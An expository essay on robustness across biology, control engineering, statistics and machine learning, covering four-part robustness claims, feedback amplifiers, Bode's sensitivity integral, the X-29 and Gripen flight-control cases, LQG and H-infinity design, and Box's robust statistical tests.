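# Robustness in biology, engineering, statistics and machine learning

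## What it means to call a system robust

Robustness is a system's ability to keep some feature of its behaviour steady when conditions inside or around it change. Biologists call an organism robust if it functions normally despite mutations or heat, and control engineers call an autopilot robust if it holds an aircraft's course in gusty air. In statistics, a robust estimate is one that a few bad readings cannot ruin. In machine learning, a robust model is one that stays accurate on data unlike the data it learned from. Hüser (2006), in *Robustness*, reviewed definitions from engineering, biology, computer science and operations research and found that they often contradict one another. He concluded that a statement about robustness is usable only if it specifies the system, the property and the kind of uncertainty.

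### The four parts of a robustness claim

In ordinary speech robustness belongs to a single thing: a healthy person is robust, and so is a reliable coffee machine. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the term in machine learning, argue that this way of talking leaves out most of what anyone would need in order to check it. They define robustness as a relation with four parts. The target is the feature that should stay stable. The disturbance is whatever changes, the range is the set of changes for which the claim holds, and the tolerance is how far the target may move and still count as stable. (Freiesleben and Grote's own words are "modifier" and "domain"; "disturbance" and "range" replace them from here on.)

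In symbols, let T₀ be the target in undisturbed conditions and Tₘ the target once someone has set the disturbance to the value m. The target is robust over the range D, with tolerance α, if

d(T₀, Tₘ) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d measures the distance between two values of the target. The words "someone has set" matter, because Freiesleben and Grote intend a causal claim. Nobody has to carry out the change; it is enough that the target would stay within tolerance if somebody did. A target that no change in the disturbance could ever move is robust only in an empty sense, as the temperature in Oslo is robust to the price of coffee. The tolerance depends on what is at stake. Freiesleben and Grote would allow less movement in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

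The table gives one example from each field, with invented numbers.

| System | Target | Disturbance | Range | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immune response | Days needed to clear a flu infection | Differences between viral strains | Strains circulating in one winter | Three days more than for a familiar strain |
| Flight controller | Pitch angle of the aircraft | Gusts of wind | Gusts of up to 15 metres per second | Two degrees from the commanded angle |
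| Average of twenty length measurements | The computed average | Recording errors | Any number in place of one reading | One millimetre |
| Image classifier | Share of test images it labels correctly | Random noise in the images | Noise up to a stated severity | Two percentage points |

Once the blanks are filled in, a claim of robustness can be proved false. The ordinary average, for example, does not meet the conditions in its row, because one reading that is a metre too long moves the average of twenty readings by 50 millimetres.

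The classifier row adapts an example from Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 74 studies in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* to work out what an audit of robustness should cover. Their list is nearly the same as Freiesleben and Grote's: a named system, a behaviour, the conditions, and a criterion for acceptance. They also warn that evidence about one kind of change does not carry over to every other kind, so a classifier that passes with noisy images may still fail in fog. However, their criterion can be a minimum, such as a minimum accuracy, whereas Freiesleben and Grote limit the movement away from a starting point. A classifier whose accuracy drops from 99% to 91% meets a minimum of 90% but exceeds a tolerance of two percentage points.

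Incomplete claims about robustness appear even in law. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness but, as *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out, it supplies no metrics or thresholds. The paper reports that the only robustness standard the EU has adopted, which covers neural networks, describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No model could meet that description, because every model performs worse under some conditions.

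A common starting point in biology is the definition in systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano's review *Biological robustness* (2004), which describes robustness as the property that lets a system maintain its functions against internal and external disturbances. This definition specifies a target (the function) and a disturbance, but leaves the user to specify the range and the tolerance. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* (Khammash, 2016) also stresses that robustness belongs to particular facets of a system, not to the system as a whole.

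Khammash's example is a standard amplifier chip. He computed its relative sensitivities, meaning the percentage change in the output for each one per cent change in a parameter. For the two parameters that describe the chip's internal gain and speed, the sensitivity is close to zero. For the two external resistors it is about −0.91 and 0.91, so an error in either resistor changes the output by nearly the same percentage. The amplifier can therefore be called robust only with respect to a particular parameter. This suits engineers because the internal gain varies a great deal in practice, while precise resistors are easy to make. Engineers also set the amplifier's gain by choosing the resistors, so they would not want it to be robust to changes in them.

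### Average and worst cases, small and large disturbances

The word "every" in Freiesleben and Grote's condition makes theirs a worst-case claim: one disturbance within the range that moves the target too far is enough to refute it. Kitano's numerical measure works differently. *Conditional robustness analysis for fragility discovery and target identification in biochemical networks* gives it as an integral over all disturbances p,

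R = ∫ ψ(p) ζ(p) dp,

where ψ(p) is the probability of the disturbance and ζ(p) is a score for how well the system performs its function under it. If a cell's production of ATP, the molecule that carries its energy, falls by 20%, the score is 0.8; if the function fails altogether, it is zero. R is therefore an average.

The two approaches can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose 100 disturbances are equally likely. One system works perfectly under 99 of them and fails completely under the other, which gives R = 0.99. A second system loses a tenth of its function under all 100, which gives R = 0.90. If the tolerance is one tenth, only the second system meets the worst-case condition.

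Which measure to use depends largely on where the disturbances come from. The average is informative if they arrive by chance, but an opponent will look for the single disturbance that works. In *Robustness*, the physicist Annick Lesne (2008) gives the example of networks in which a few nodes have very many links. These networks withstand the random loss of nodes but fall apart when an attacker removes the best-connected ones, whereas the two kinds of damage have much the same effect on networks with randomly placed links. Averages also require probabilities, and Freiesleben and Grote doubt that anyone can assign sensible ones to the settings in which a machine-learning model might end up.

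The size of the disturbance also matters. For small disturbances, derivatives such as Khammash's sensitivities are enough. In the corresponding test for a system at equilibrium, which Lesne describes, the investigator replaces the equations of motion with their linear approximation near the equilibrium and checks that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, which means that small displacements die away. Large disturbances require much more work, because the investigator has to find the basin of attraction, the whole set of starting states from which the system returns to equilibrium. No method does this for every system. The investigator can simulate a grid of starting points or, more rigorously, guess a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling along every path until it reaches zero at the equilibrium, but such a function does not always exist.

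Calling a system robust to small changes leaves open how small the changes must be. *Robust Classification in ML* (2026), a logical treatment, has a similar gap. It defines a classification as robust at a point if the classification holds throughout some neighbourhood of that point. The neighbourhood may be tiny, so a practical claim needs to state a radius. A classifier with this property at every point of a connected input space would have to give every input the same label.

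Lesne also distinguishes brief disturbances from permanent ones, and changes to a parameter from the removal of a part. A system may return to its earlier state after a brief disturbance, but it has to find a way to function with a permanent change. Changing a parameter is milder and easier to handle than removing a part. Ay (2020) treats the removal of parts as the central case in *Ingredients for robustness*, where a core property of a robust system is that it keeps functioning after losing some of its components.

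### Stability, resilience, adaptation and generalisation

Four neighbouring words often stand in for robustness, and each differs from it in a way that affects what one would measure.

Robustness differs from stability in that it usually concerns a system's function rather than its state. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, survive extreme drying by shutting down their metabolism almost completely, and become active again when water returns. Almost everything about their internal state changes, but they stay alive. Robustness and stability are the same only when a system's function is to maintain a state, such as a steady body temperature.

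A resilient system may stop functioning for a while, if it later recovers. In *Contested logistics* (2025), a study of roads and railways under attack or disruption, a robust network keeps working during the shock, while a resilient one absorbs the shock and recovers quickly. Proverbio, Katz and Giordano (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology*, add that resilience often implies recovery from extreme or unforeseen events, which a robustness claim with a stated range does not cover. A system can have either property without the other. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some teams of software agents performed reliably under constant noise but could not recover from an unusual starting position, while others recovered but performed unreliably under the noise.

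Lesne thinks the distinction between robustness and recovery is less sharp than it looks. When a new species invades an ecosystem, some native species may seem to vanish and then return over a few generations. An observer who watches for a season sees the ecosystem collapse and recover, but one who compares it before and after, and tolerates large differences, would call it robust. This seems right, and is a reason to state the time scale as well as the tolerance.

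Adaptation means changing the system in response to the disturbance. The engineering paper *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from robustness with a medical analogy. Robust people stay healthy through a variety of viruses without altering their habits, whereas adaptive people watch their health and take medicine or change how they live. The paper counts both abilities as aspects of resilience, which shows how unsettled the vocabulary is. Whether a response counts as robustness or adaptation also depends on which property of the system is being considered. At high altitude, the body makes extra red blood cells to compensate for the thinner air. The composition of the blood adapts, which protects the supply of oxygen to the tissues.

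Generalisation is a term from machine learning. A model generalises if it makes few errors on new data from the same source as its training data, and robustness becomes the issue when the source changes. Freiesleben and Grote use the example of a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. New patients from the same population, scanned on the same machines, test its generalisation; images from other X-ray devices test its robustness. They treat good generalisation as a precondition, because stability is worth nothing if the performance was poor to begin with. A model that labels every patient healthy is perfectly stable. (Philosophers of science also call a result robust when different models or analyses agree on it, which is a separate use of the word.)

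### Feedback, forward design and reverse engineering

Many robust systems rely on feedback, which uses a system's output to adjust its input. In 1927, Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, stabilised telephone amplifiers by reversing the sign of part of the output and returning it to the input.

Black wanted his amplifier to have a constant gain, and he knew which components varied. This is forward design, in which someone specifies the target, the range and the tolerance, and then builds a system to meet them. Engineers often add a budget. Hüser quotes the quality engineer Genichi Taguchi, who defines a product as robust when its performance varies as little as possible with manufacturing, use and ageing, at the lowest manufacturing cost.

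Cells have no written specification, so a biologist who wants to know why a cell is robust has to reverse engineer it, observing and disturbing it to infer how it works and what each part is for. Embryologists, for example, deliberately induce abnormalities in developing embryos. When a disturbance derails development, they have found a gene or a stage that the embryo cannot do without. But biologists also have to guess which quantities a cell is holding steady. If a quantity varies widely, the cell may be regulating it badly, or may be letting it vary in order to keep another one steady.

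Biologists also seldom know the numerical parameters of the systems they study, though they may know the topology, meaning which parts act on which. Proverbio and colleagues therefore distinguish two strengths of claim. They call a property structural if it follows from the topology and a few qualitative assumptions, whatever the parameters are, and robust if it holds for all parameters within a bounded set. The range can be wide in nature. The circadian clock, one of their examples, keeps the same frequency while its parameters vary over orders of magnitude.

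Machine-learning models fall between the two situations. Developers choose the data, the architecture and the measure of error, which is forward design. Training then produces the solution, which is opaque enough that finding out why it is or isn't robust requires probing it, much as a biologist probes a cell.

### Do the fields share one concept?

Csete and Doyle (2002), in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, argue that organisms and advanced technologies are organised far more alike than most people appreciate. Both have modules and layers of feedback, and the need to cope with uncertain environments drives the complexity of both. Kitano takes a similar view in *Biological robustness*, describing the principles behind robustness as universal to organisms and sophisticated engineered systems. *The natural defense system and the normative self model* later extends the idea to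 immunity, treating robustness as the concept that unifies the body's defences and drawing on Csete and Doyle's comparison of organisms with aircraft.

The most concrete evidence for the resemblance comes from Khammash, who compared the amplifier with a model of a gene whose protein represses its own production. Approximating the repression by a straight line near the steady state makes the equations of the two systems identical. Their sensitivities also follow a similar pattern. A one per cent change in the production rate changes the protein level by one per cent without repression, but by only about 0.22 per cent with it. In exchange, the protein level becomes sensitive to the number of protein copies that must join together to block the gene, with a sensitivity of about 2, though Khammash expects this number of copies to vary little. A comparison of two simple circuits cannot settle whether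 an immune system or a neural network works on the same principles.

Freiesleben and Grote argue more narrowly that "robustness" in machine learning is not an umbrella term for unrelated phenomena, because the cases they examine all fit the four-part form. These cases include changes in the data, deliberate attacks on a model, and the stability of the explanations that accompany its predictions. For other fields, they say only that the framework could be partially useful.

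Lesne is the main dissenter, arguing that the meaning of robustness depends crucially on the kind of disturbance and that the notions physicists developed do not cover living systems. She finds two levels of robustness in physics, that of a state and that of the mechanism that produces it. Living and artificial systems have further levels: a function may persist while the means of performing it change, regulation may protect that function, and the regulation may itself adapt to a lasting change in the surroundings. Robustness at one level can require its absence at another, since a stable function often needs flexible parts. Lesne advises against using the word "robustness" on its own in biology.

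The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Lesne accepts that a claim about robustness must name a feature and a set of disturbances, and she also asks for a tolerance. Her levels fit the four-part form if each is treated as a separate target. The fit is imperfect because Lesne wants a time scale, which Freiesleben and Grote do not list separately, and Kitano's average does not match their worst-case condition. The fields most plausibly share a way of stating claims about robustness. Finding out whether they also share mechanisms requires studying particular systems, since a common vocabulary is not evidence of common mechanisms. After his own survey, Hüser suspected that a general theorem of robustness might not exist.

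### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof can cover every disturbance in a range, including the infinitely many that nobody will ever test, so it is the natural support for a worst-case claim. However, it applies to a mathematical description of the system. For a classifier, that description can be the trained model itself. Owotogbe and colleagues describe formal verification as checking whether a condition holds throughout a defined region of inputs, which requires considerable computation. For an aircraft or a cell, the description is an approximation, and its accuracy is an empirical question.

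Experiments test the real system, including everything a model leaves out, but only under the disturbances that someone applied. They can refute a worst-case claim with a single failure, but they cannot prove it, however many tests the system passes.

Biologists often compute the score in Kitano's measure by simulation, which allows many more trials than a laboratory does. The results depend on the model's assumptions and, as Lesne explains, on rounding. A computer rounds every number, and this acts as a small, constant disturbance of the system's laws. Simulations therefore faithfully reproduce only features that can withstand a little noise. A sharp transition between two kinds of behaviour, for instance, appears as a blurred zone.

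A benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases with a common score, such as a set of images at several levels of blur. It lets people compare models, but because the score is usually an average, a high score is weak evidence that a model will handle the worst input a determined attacker could find. Owotogbe and colleagues note that an earlier assessment may no longer represent the system people are using once the incoming data, the model or the conditions of use have changed.

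## What proofs establish about feedback control

Much of the mathematics of robust control grew out of a problem with telephone amplifiers. In the 1920s the Bell System sent long-distance calls through chains of vacuum-tube amplifiers. Each amplifier's gain, the factor by which it enlarged the signal, drifted with the age and temperature of the tubes and with the supply voltage. Small drifts added up along the chain. Harold Black later recalled (quoted in Khammash) that somebody had to readjust the current in the tubes every hour, day and night.

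Black first tried to cancel the amplifier's distortion. He scaled the output down to the size of the input and subtracted one from the other, which left only the distortion. He then amplified this separately and used it to cancel the distortion in the output. *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier* (Kline, 1993) reports that the scheme needed more precise balancing than anyone could maintain in practice. On 2 August 1927, on the ferry to work, Black sketched the feedback amplifier on a blank page of his newspaper. The amplifier would have far more gain than it needed, and the feedback would remove the excess. The patent office objected to many of his claims, apparently because the idea contradicted accepted theory, and granted the patent only in December 1937.

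### Why feedback steadies an amplifier

Let A be the amplifier's gain, u the input signal, y the output, and β the fraction of the output that returns to the input. The amplifier then receives u − βy and multiplies it by A, so y = A(u − βy). With u = 1, this gives

y = A / (1 + Aβ).

When Aβ is much larger than 1, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and y is close to 1/β. The output then depends almost entirely on the feedback path, which can consist of a few resistors.

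Suppose β is 1/11. With A = 200,000 the output is 10.9994, and with A = 100,000 it is 10.9988. Halving A changes the output by about 0.006%, whereas without feedback it would halve the output. The drawback is that an amplifier capable of a gain of 200,000 delivers a gain of about 11.

*Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934) also reports a large measured improvement. Black designed the amplifier with 40 decibels more gain than needed, a factor of 10,000 in power. Raising the supply voltage from 240 to 260 volts changed the gain by less than 0.01 decibels, compared with about 0.7 decibels in a conventional amplifier of similar size. Distortion fell by 40 decibels. In a field trial at Morristown, New Jersey, 70 of the amplifiers worked well when connected one after another.

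Black also pointed out that feedback does not reduce errors in the feedback path itself, which reach the output almost in full. This is why Khammash found a sensitivity of about 0.91 for the external resistors of his amplifier chip, the 741. With resistors R₁ and R₂, the output is approximately 1 + R₂/R₁. If R₂ is ten times R₁, the output is 11. Increasing R₂ by 1% raises the output by 0.91%, to 11.1.

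### Loop gain and the sensitivity function

The product Aβ is the loop gain, L, the amplification that a signal undergoes in one trip around the loop. From it, engineers calculate the sensitivity function,

S = 1 / (1 + L).

S is the percentage change in the output for a one per cent change in A, about 0.000055 in the example above. It is also the fraction of an outside disturbance that remains after feedback. If a disturbance d enters at the output y, the loop subtracts L times the output from it, so y = d − Ly, which gives y = Sd. Feedback removes nine tenths of the disturbance when the size of S is 0.1, and makes the disturbance larger when it is above 1.

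S can exceed 1 because signals take time to go around the loop. Engineers treat any fluctuation as a sum of sine waves, and at each frequency L is a complex number that gives how much the loop scales the wave and how much it delays it. A slow wave returns nearly in step, so subtracting it reduces the fluctuation, as intended. A faster wave may return half a cycle late, and subtracting it then has the same effect as adding it in step. If L is −0.5 at some frequency, S is 2. If L is −1, S is infinite and the loop oscillates with no input, which telephone engineers called singing.

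Black suspected that an amplifier would sing whenever a signal came back in step and at least as large as it started. His experiments suggested a more complicated rule, and his colleague Harry Nyquist published the exact one in 1932. Plot L in the complex plane for all frequencies, together with its mirror image. If the amplifier is stable without feedback, it is stable with feedback as long as the curve does not encircle the point −1. (Black's paper uses the opposite sign, so its critical point is +1.)

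The distance from the curve to −1 is the size of 1 + L, which equals one divided by the size of S. The peak of S therefore shows how near the loop comes to instability. A peak of 2 means the curve is half a unit from −1 at its closest. Engineers also use two older measures of distance. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can change before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the extra delay the loop can withstand, in degrees of a cycle.

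### Why integral feedback removes constant errors

Feedback proportional to the current error reduces the effect of a constant disturbance but does not eliminate it. With a loop gain of 19, for example, one twentieth of the effect remains. Similarly, a heater whose power is proportional to the shortfall in temperature would produce no heat at the chosen temperature, so in a cold room it settles somewhat below that temperature.

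Integral feedback acts on the accumulated past error instead. While the room is too cold, the accumulated error grows, and the heating grows with it. The accumulated error stops changing only when the present error is zero, so if the temperature settles at all, it must settle at the chosen value. Khammash explains that an integrator has a gain of 1/ω for a sine wave of frequency ω. The gain is infinite for a constant signal, for which ω is zero, and this makes S zero at that frequency.

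The argument does not depend on how powerful the heater is or how fast the room loses heat, as long as the loop is stable and the heater can supply enough power. Integral feedback is therefore a natural candidate to explain how a living cell returns to exactly the same output after a lasting change, as some bacteria do. However, the result applies only to constant disturbances, and it requires an accurate measurement. A thermometer that reads one degree too high will leave the room one degree too cold.

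### Bode's integral

It would be convenient to make S small at every frequency, but a theorem of Hendrik Bode, another Bell Labs researcher, rules this out for a large class of systems. In its general form it is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pₖ),

where S(jω) is the sensitivity function at frequency ω and the pₖ are the unstable poles of the loop gain. An unstable pole is a rate of runaway growth: without control, a deviation with pole p grows as e^(pt). The theorem assumes a linear system with one input and one output, whose properties do not change over time and which is stable with the feedback in place. The loop gain must also fall off quickly enough at high frequencies, which means having at least two more poles than zeros. If there are no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero, the case that *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) attributes to Bode.

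The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If the system is stable without feedback, the negative and positive areas are equal. A controller that cuts disturbances tenfold over one band of frequencies must therefore amplify them elsewhere, for example by about 26% over a band ten times as wide. If the system is unstable without feedback, the positive area must be larger than the negative one.

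Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, centred his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable* on this theorem and published it with notes on later events (Stein, 2003). He called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can choose where to pile the dirt but cannot get rid of it.

Stein argues that a designer cannot, in practice, make the amplification harmless by spreading it thinly over infinitely many frequencies. Doing so would require the loop gain to follow a precise curve over a very wide range of high frequencies, where real equipment bends, lags and departs from its model. Each system has what he calls an available bandwidth. Above this frequency, the designer can ensure only that the loop gain dies away, so nearly all the amplification must take place below it. The available bandwidth is a judgment about hardware and does not follow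 from the theorem, but without it the theorem sets no useful limit.

Balancing a stick on one's hand shows the effect. If all the mass is at the top, a stick of length ℓ has an unstable pole of √(g/ℓ), where g is gravitational acceleration, so shorter sticks fall faster. Stein put a person's available bandwidth at about 2 hertz. If the person keeps S as low as possible across that range, S peaks at about 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.8 for 25 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres. At such high values, a slight imperfection in the person's movements is enough to make the loop unstable.

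Freudenberg and Looze (1985), in *Right half plane poles and zeros and design tradeoffs in feedback systems*, derived integral limits from zeros as well as from unstable poles. Systems with these zeros first respond in the wrong direction. Khammash gives the example of rear-wheel steering, which first moves a vehicle slightly the wrong way and makes it very hard to control at speed. No controller can remove this limit, but a change of topology, such as steering with the front wheels, does. Almost all road vehicles steer this way, except for slow ones such as forklift trucks.

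### The X-29

Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so when the nose rose, the extra lift pushed it up further. The designers wanted slight instability at supersonic speeds, because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards and cancels some of the lift. But at subsonic speeds the centre of lift moves forward and the instability becomes severe. The unstable pole reached 6 radians per second, so a deviation would double in about 0.12 seconds. Stein compared flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

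To find the available bandwidth, he listed the frequency up to which each part of the control loop behaved predictably.

| Part of the loop | Approximate limit (radians per second) |
|---|---|
| Motion sensors | 120 or more |
| Air flow around the control surfaces | 100 |
| Actuators that move the surfaces | 70 |
| Bending of the fuselage | 40 |
| Flight computers | 30–40 |

He took 40 as the limit. He then assumed a favourable shape for the sensitivity function: it rises steadily up to 3 radians per second, the range in which the aircraft had to perform well, stays flat at its peak M up to 40, and then returns to 1. Putting this shape into Bode's integral gives

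M = exp[(πp + Ω₁) / Ωₐ] = exp[(6π + 3) / 40] ≈ 1.7,

where p is the unstable pole, Ω₁ the upper end of the performance range and Ωₐ the available bandwidth. Stein gives about 1.75. A controller he derived with nearly this shape had a phase margin of 35 degrees, while the military specification required 45. By the same formula, a peak low enough to guarantee 45 degrees would have required an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second, roughly double what the aircraft had.

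Several teams had already used optimisation software to search for an acceptable controller for the X-29, and had disagreed over who was making the mistake. None found one, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption from the specification. Stein argued that a short calculation at the start would have settled the disagreement. The loop measured in flight closely matched the one he derived from Bode's integral.

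A recent re-examination supports the theorem but weakens the case for the bandwidth used in the calculation. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rebuilt detailed linear models of the X-29. He computed the integral for three versions of one control loop and each time obtained 9.5872, which is π times the unstable pole, as Bode's theorem requires. He agreed with Stein that 40 radians per second was an appropriate bandwidth, but disagreed about why. The fuselage began to bend only at about 70 radians per second, and the main limit was an actuator that started to lag at about 20. A part of the controller that compensates for lag had raised the effective bandwidth from about 25 to 40.

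The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein treated it as a property of the hardware. The integral holds for every controller, but the figure of 1.75 does not. In Grauer's models of the most unstable flight condition, the peak was 2.7 with the main control system and 2.0 with the backup, although the phase margin was about 35 degrees in both.

Grauer then tried the method on NASA's X-59, a supersonic aircraft designed for a quiet sonic boom. It is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its structure begins to vibrate at about half the frequency. With a bandwidth estimated from the hardware, Stein's formula predicted more robustness than the detailed models did. Grauer concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design.

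### Optimal controllers without margins

Bode's integral limits how good a controller can be, but a controller can fall far short of that limit even when it is optimal by its own criterion. By the 1970s, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control was the standard way to compute the best controller for a given model. The designer supplies a linear model, the strength of the random noise, and weights for squared deviations and squared control effort, and the method finds the controller with the lowest average weighted sum. A controller of this family that can measure every variable exactly has a guaranteed phase margin of 60 degrees and a gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of two. Engineers did not know whether any guarantee remained when the controller had to estimate those variables from noisy measurements, as an LQG controller does.

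Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered the question in a three-word abstract: "There are none." His proof is a counterexample with two variables, one input and one measurement. The designer chooses a weight q on deviations and a noise strength σ, from which the optimal controller follows. Doyle then supposed that the real input was m times as strong as in the model, with m = 1 if the model is right. For the loop to be stable, the coefficients of a certain polynomial must all be positive, and one of them is

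1 + (1 − m)df, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

This coefficient reaches zero when m = 1 + 1/(df). When q and σ are both 1, an input about 5.6% stronger than modelled is enough to make the loop unstable. When both are 10,000, about 0.01% is enough. Since df grows without limit as q and σ increase, no margin, however small, holds for every LQG controller.

The proof rules out a general guarantee of good margins, but it does not establish how often LQG controllers are fragile in practice. Even for Doyle's system, a different description of the noise can produce an LQG controller with good margins. Doyle recommended that designers test the margins of each controller, and suggested adding fictitious noise to the calculation to improve them. LQG controllers can be fragile because the calculation minimises an average over random noise and assumes the model is exact, so it does not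 penalise relying on the model too heavily.

### Designing for a set of possible systems

In robust control, the specification includes errors in the model. Dahleh and Verghese describe two goals in *Robust Stability in SISO Systems*. Robust stability means the loop stays stable despite uncertainty about the system, and robust performance means it also continues to perform acceptably. This is forward design, with errors in the model as the disturbances.

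The designer begins with a nominal model, P₀, the best available description of the system. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems*, such models are usually accurate for slow signals and less accurate for fast ones. Sometimes engineers leave out fast effects they know about, and sometimes measuring those effects would cost more than the project justifies.

The next step is to describe how wrong the model could be. A common form is

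P = P₀(1 + WΔ),

where P is the real system, W is the largest relative error at each frequency, and Δ is any stable system whose size never exceeds 1. W might be 0.1 for slow signals and more than 1 for very fast ones. This defines a whole family of systems, and the controller has to stabilise all of them.

A short calculation shows when it does. Let T = L/(1 + L), which is the response of the closed loop to a command. The error changes the loop gain from L to L(1 + WΔ), and

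1 + L(1 + WΔ) = (1 + L)(1 + TWΔ).

The loop reaches the edge of instability when the left-hand side is zero. The factor 1 + L is not zero at any frequency, because the controller stabilises the nominal model. The other factor is zero only if TWΔ = −1, which cannot happen if the magnitude of TW is below 1 at every frequency. This is a case of the small-gain theorem, which states that a signal that shrinks on every trip around a loop cannot build up. LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* writes the condition as ‖TW‖∞ < 1, where ‖TW‖∞, the H-infinity norm, is the peak magnitude of TW over all frequencies.

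If T peaks at 2, the condition guarantees stability for all relative errors below 50%. The loop can tolerate much larger errors at frequencies where T is small. Where T is 0.05, the error can be almost 20 times the modelled response. T is usually small for fast signals, so a poor model of the response to them is often good enough. The condition is also necessary for this family, because if the peak of WT is 1 or more, some system in the family makes the loop unstable.

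Instability and delay set a lower limit on the peak of T. According to the lecture slides *Universal laws and architectures*, a system with unstable pole p and reaction delay τ has a peak of at least e^(pτ), whatever the controller. For a person with a delay of 0.2 seconds balancing a 25-centimetre stick, the peak is at least 3.5, so no strategy could guarantee stability against relative errors of 29% at all frequencies.

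After defining the family of systems, the designer can search for a controller. A computer can reliably calculate the H-infinity norm, so the designer can check robust stability by checking one number. *Robustness analysis for unstructured uncertainty* adds that there are methods for computing the controller that makes the norm as small as possible. Designers usually include a weighted version of S in the same calculation, to keep disturbances small. S and T cannot both be close to zero at the same frequency, because S + T = 1. Designers usually compromise by making S small for slow signals, where performance matters and the model is good, and T small for fast ones. The lecture notes *Theory of Robust Control* interpret the method as a game in which one player chooses the controller and the other chooses the most damaging disturbance. LQG, by contrast, averages over disturbances.

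The small-gain condition can be stricter than necessary. If an aircraft's mass and the speed of its actuators are both uncertain, a single bound on the total error also covers many errors that no combination of mass and speed could produce, and protecting against them reduces performance. The structured singular value accounts for where the errors arise. It is one divided by the size of the smallest error of the permitted kind that makes the loop unstable. Exact values are hard to compute for large problems, so engineers generally use upper and lower bounds. To design a controller with this measure, they alternate between improving the controller and adjusting scaling factors that represent the structure of the errors. This often works well but may not find the best controller.

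Finally, the designer checks the result against more detailed models and then against the real system. For the X-59, which has a more traditional controller, engineers derived linear models from the full simulation at 1,303 combinations of speed, altitude, weight and configuration, and Grauer examined 203 of them, including the most unstable. He recommends calculating the margins directly from such models and running many simulations with randomly varied conditions. If no controller passes, the designer has to accept a less demanding specification, improve the hardware or change the aircraft.

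### Errors outside the assumed set

A robustness proof gives no assurance about systems outside the assumed set, which often excludes systems with actuator limits. A linear model lets a control surface move any distance at any speed, but real surfaces have limited range and speed. Suppose a deviation x in an unstable system grows at the rate px, and the controller can reduce that rate by at most U. Once x exceeds U/p, it keeps growing whatever the controller does. As Stein stressed, feedback can therefore stabilize an unstable system only within a limited region.

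Limits on speed have a similar effect. Stein simulated the X-29 with realistic limits on how fast its control surfaces could move. The simulated aircraft responded to small commands as the linear theory predicted, although it overshot by about 100%. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their maximum speed, and a slight further increase sent the aircraft out of control.

This happened to the Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a fighter about half as unstable as the X-29. On 2 February 1989, a prototype crashed on landing during one of its first test flights. The cause was an unstable oscillation in which the control surfaces reached their limits. The Gripen had three digital control channels and three analogue backups to protect against equipment failure, but press reports at the time indicated that the control hardware had worked. A majority vote among channels cannot correct a flaw in the control law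 they all use.

The crash does not contradict any of the theorems, because they apply to linear models, which leave out the speed limits. Engineers redesigned the control laws and tested them again, but in August 1993 a Gripen crashed for similar reasons. A second redesign fixed the problem.

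## What proofs and reanalyses establish about statistical methods

Statisticians use "robust" in three senses. A robust estimator changes little when a few readings are wrong. A robust inference, such as a significance test, stays accurate when one of its assumptions is false. A robust finding holds up under other reasonable analyses of the same question. Mathematicians can prove results about estimators and inferences for a stated range of departures from the assumptions, much as control engineers prove stability for a stated family of aircraft. It is harder to prove that a finding is robust, because nobody can list every reasonable analysis. Much of the evidence about findings comes from giving the same data to many people to analyze.

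### Inferences that survive a false assumption

The term grew out of industrial testing. In 1947 George Box, a statistics student in London, took a summer job at Imperial Chemical Industries. His laboratory flexed rubber and plastic until they broke, and wore samples down to see how much weight they lost. The usual tests for comparing materials assume that errors follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, and are independent. Box doubted both assumptions. A sample breaks at its weakest point, so breaking strengths are unlikely to be normal, and successive measurements of wear on the same sample are related.

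Box's 1953 paper, *Non-normality and tests on variances*, found that tests comparing averages are far less sensitive to non-normal data than tests comparing variances. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Box later recalled that it was the first paper to use "robust" to mean insensitive to violated assumptions. The journal's referee opposed publication, but the editor overruled him.

A short calculation shows why the two kinds of test differ. The average of n independent readings has a sampling variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one reading. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, and for large n the average is itself close to normal. A test on averages therefore becomes more accurate as data accumulate. The sampling variance of a sample variance is about

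(2 + γ)σ⁴ / n,

where γ, the excess kurtosis, measures how heavy the tails of the distribution are and is zero for normal data. Bartlett's test, the standard test for equal variances, assumes that γ is zero. If γ is 2, the sampling variance is twice what the test assumes. In large samples, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time then gives one about 17% of the time when it compares two groups, and about 49% of the time when it compares ten. More data do not help, because the factor of two does not depend on n.

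Statisticians often ran Bartlett's test as a check before comparing averages. Box compared this to putting to sea in a rowing boat to find out whether the water was calm enough for an ocean liner.

Tests on averages withstand only some violations of their assumptions, however. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, as might happen with Box's wear measurements, the average has about three times the sampling variance that the standard formula gives. A 5% test of whether the true average is zero then gives a false alarm about 26% of the time.

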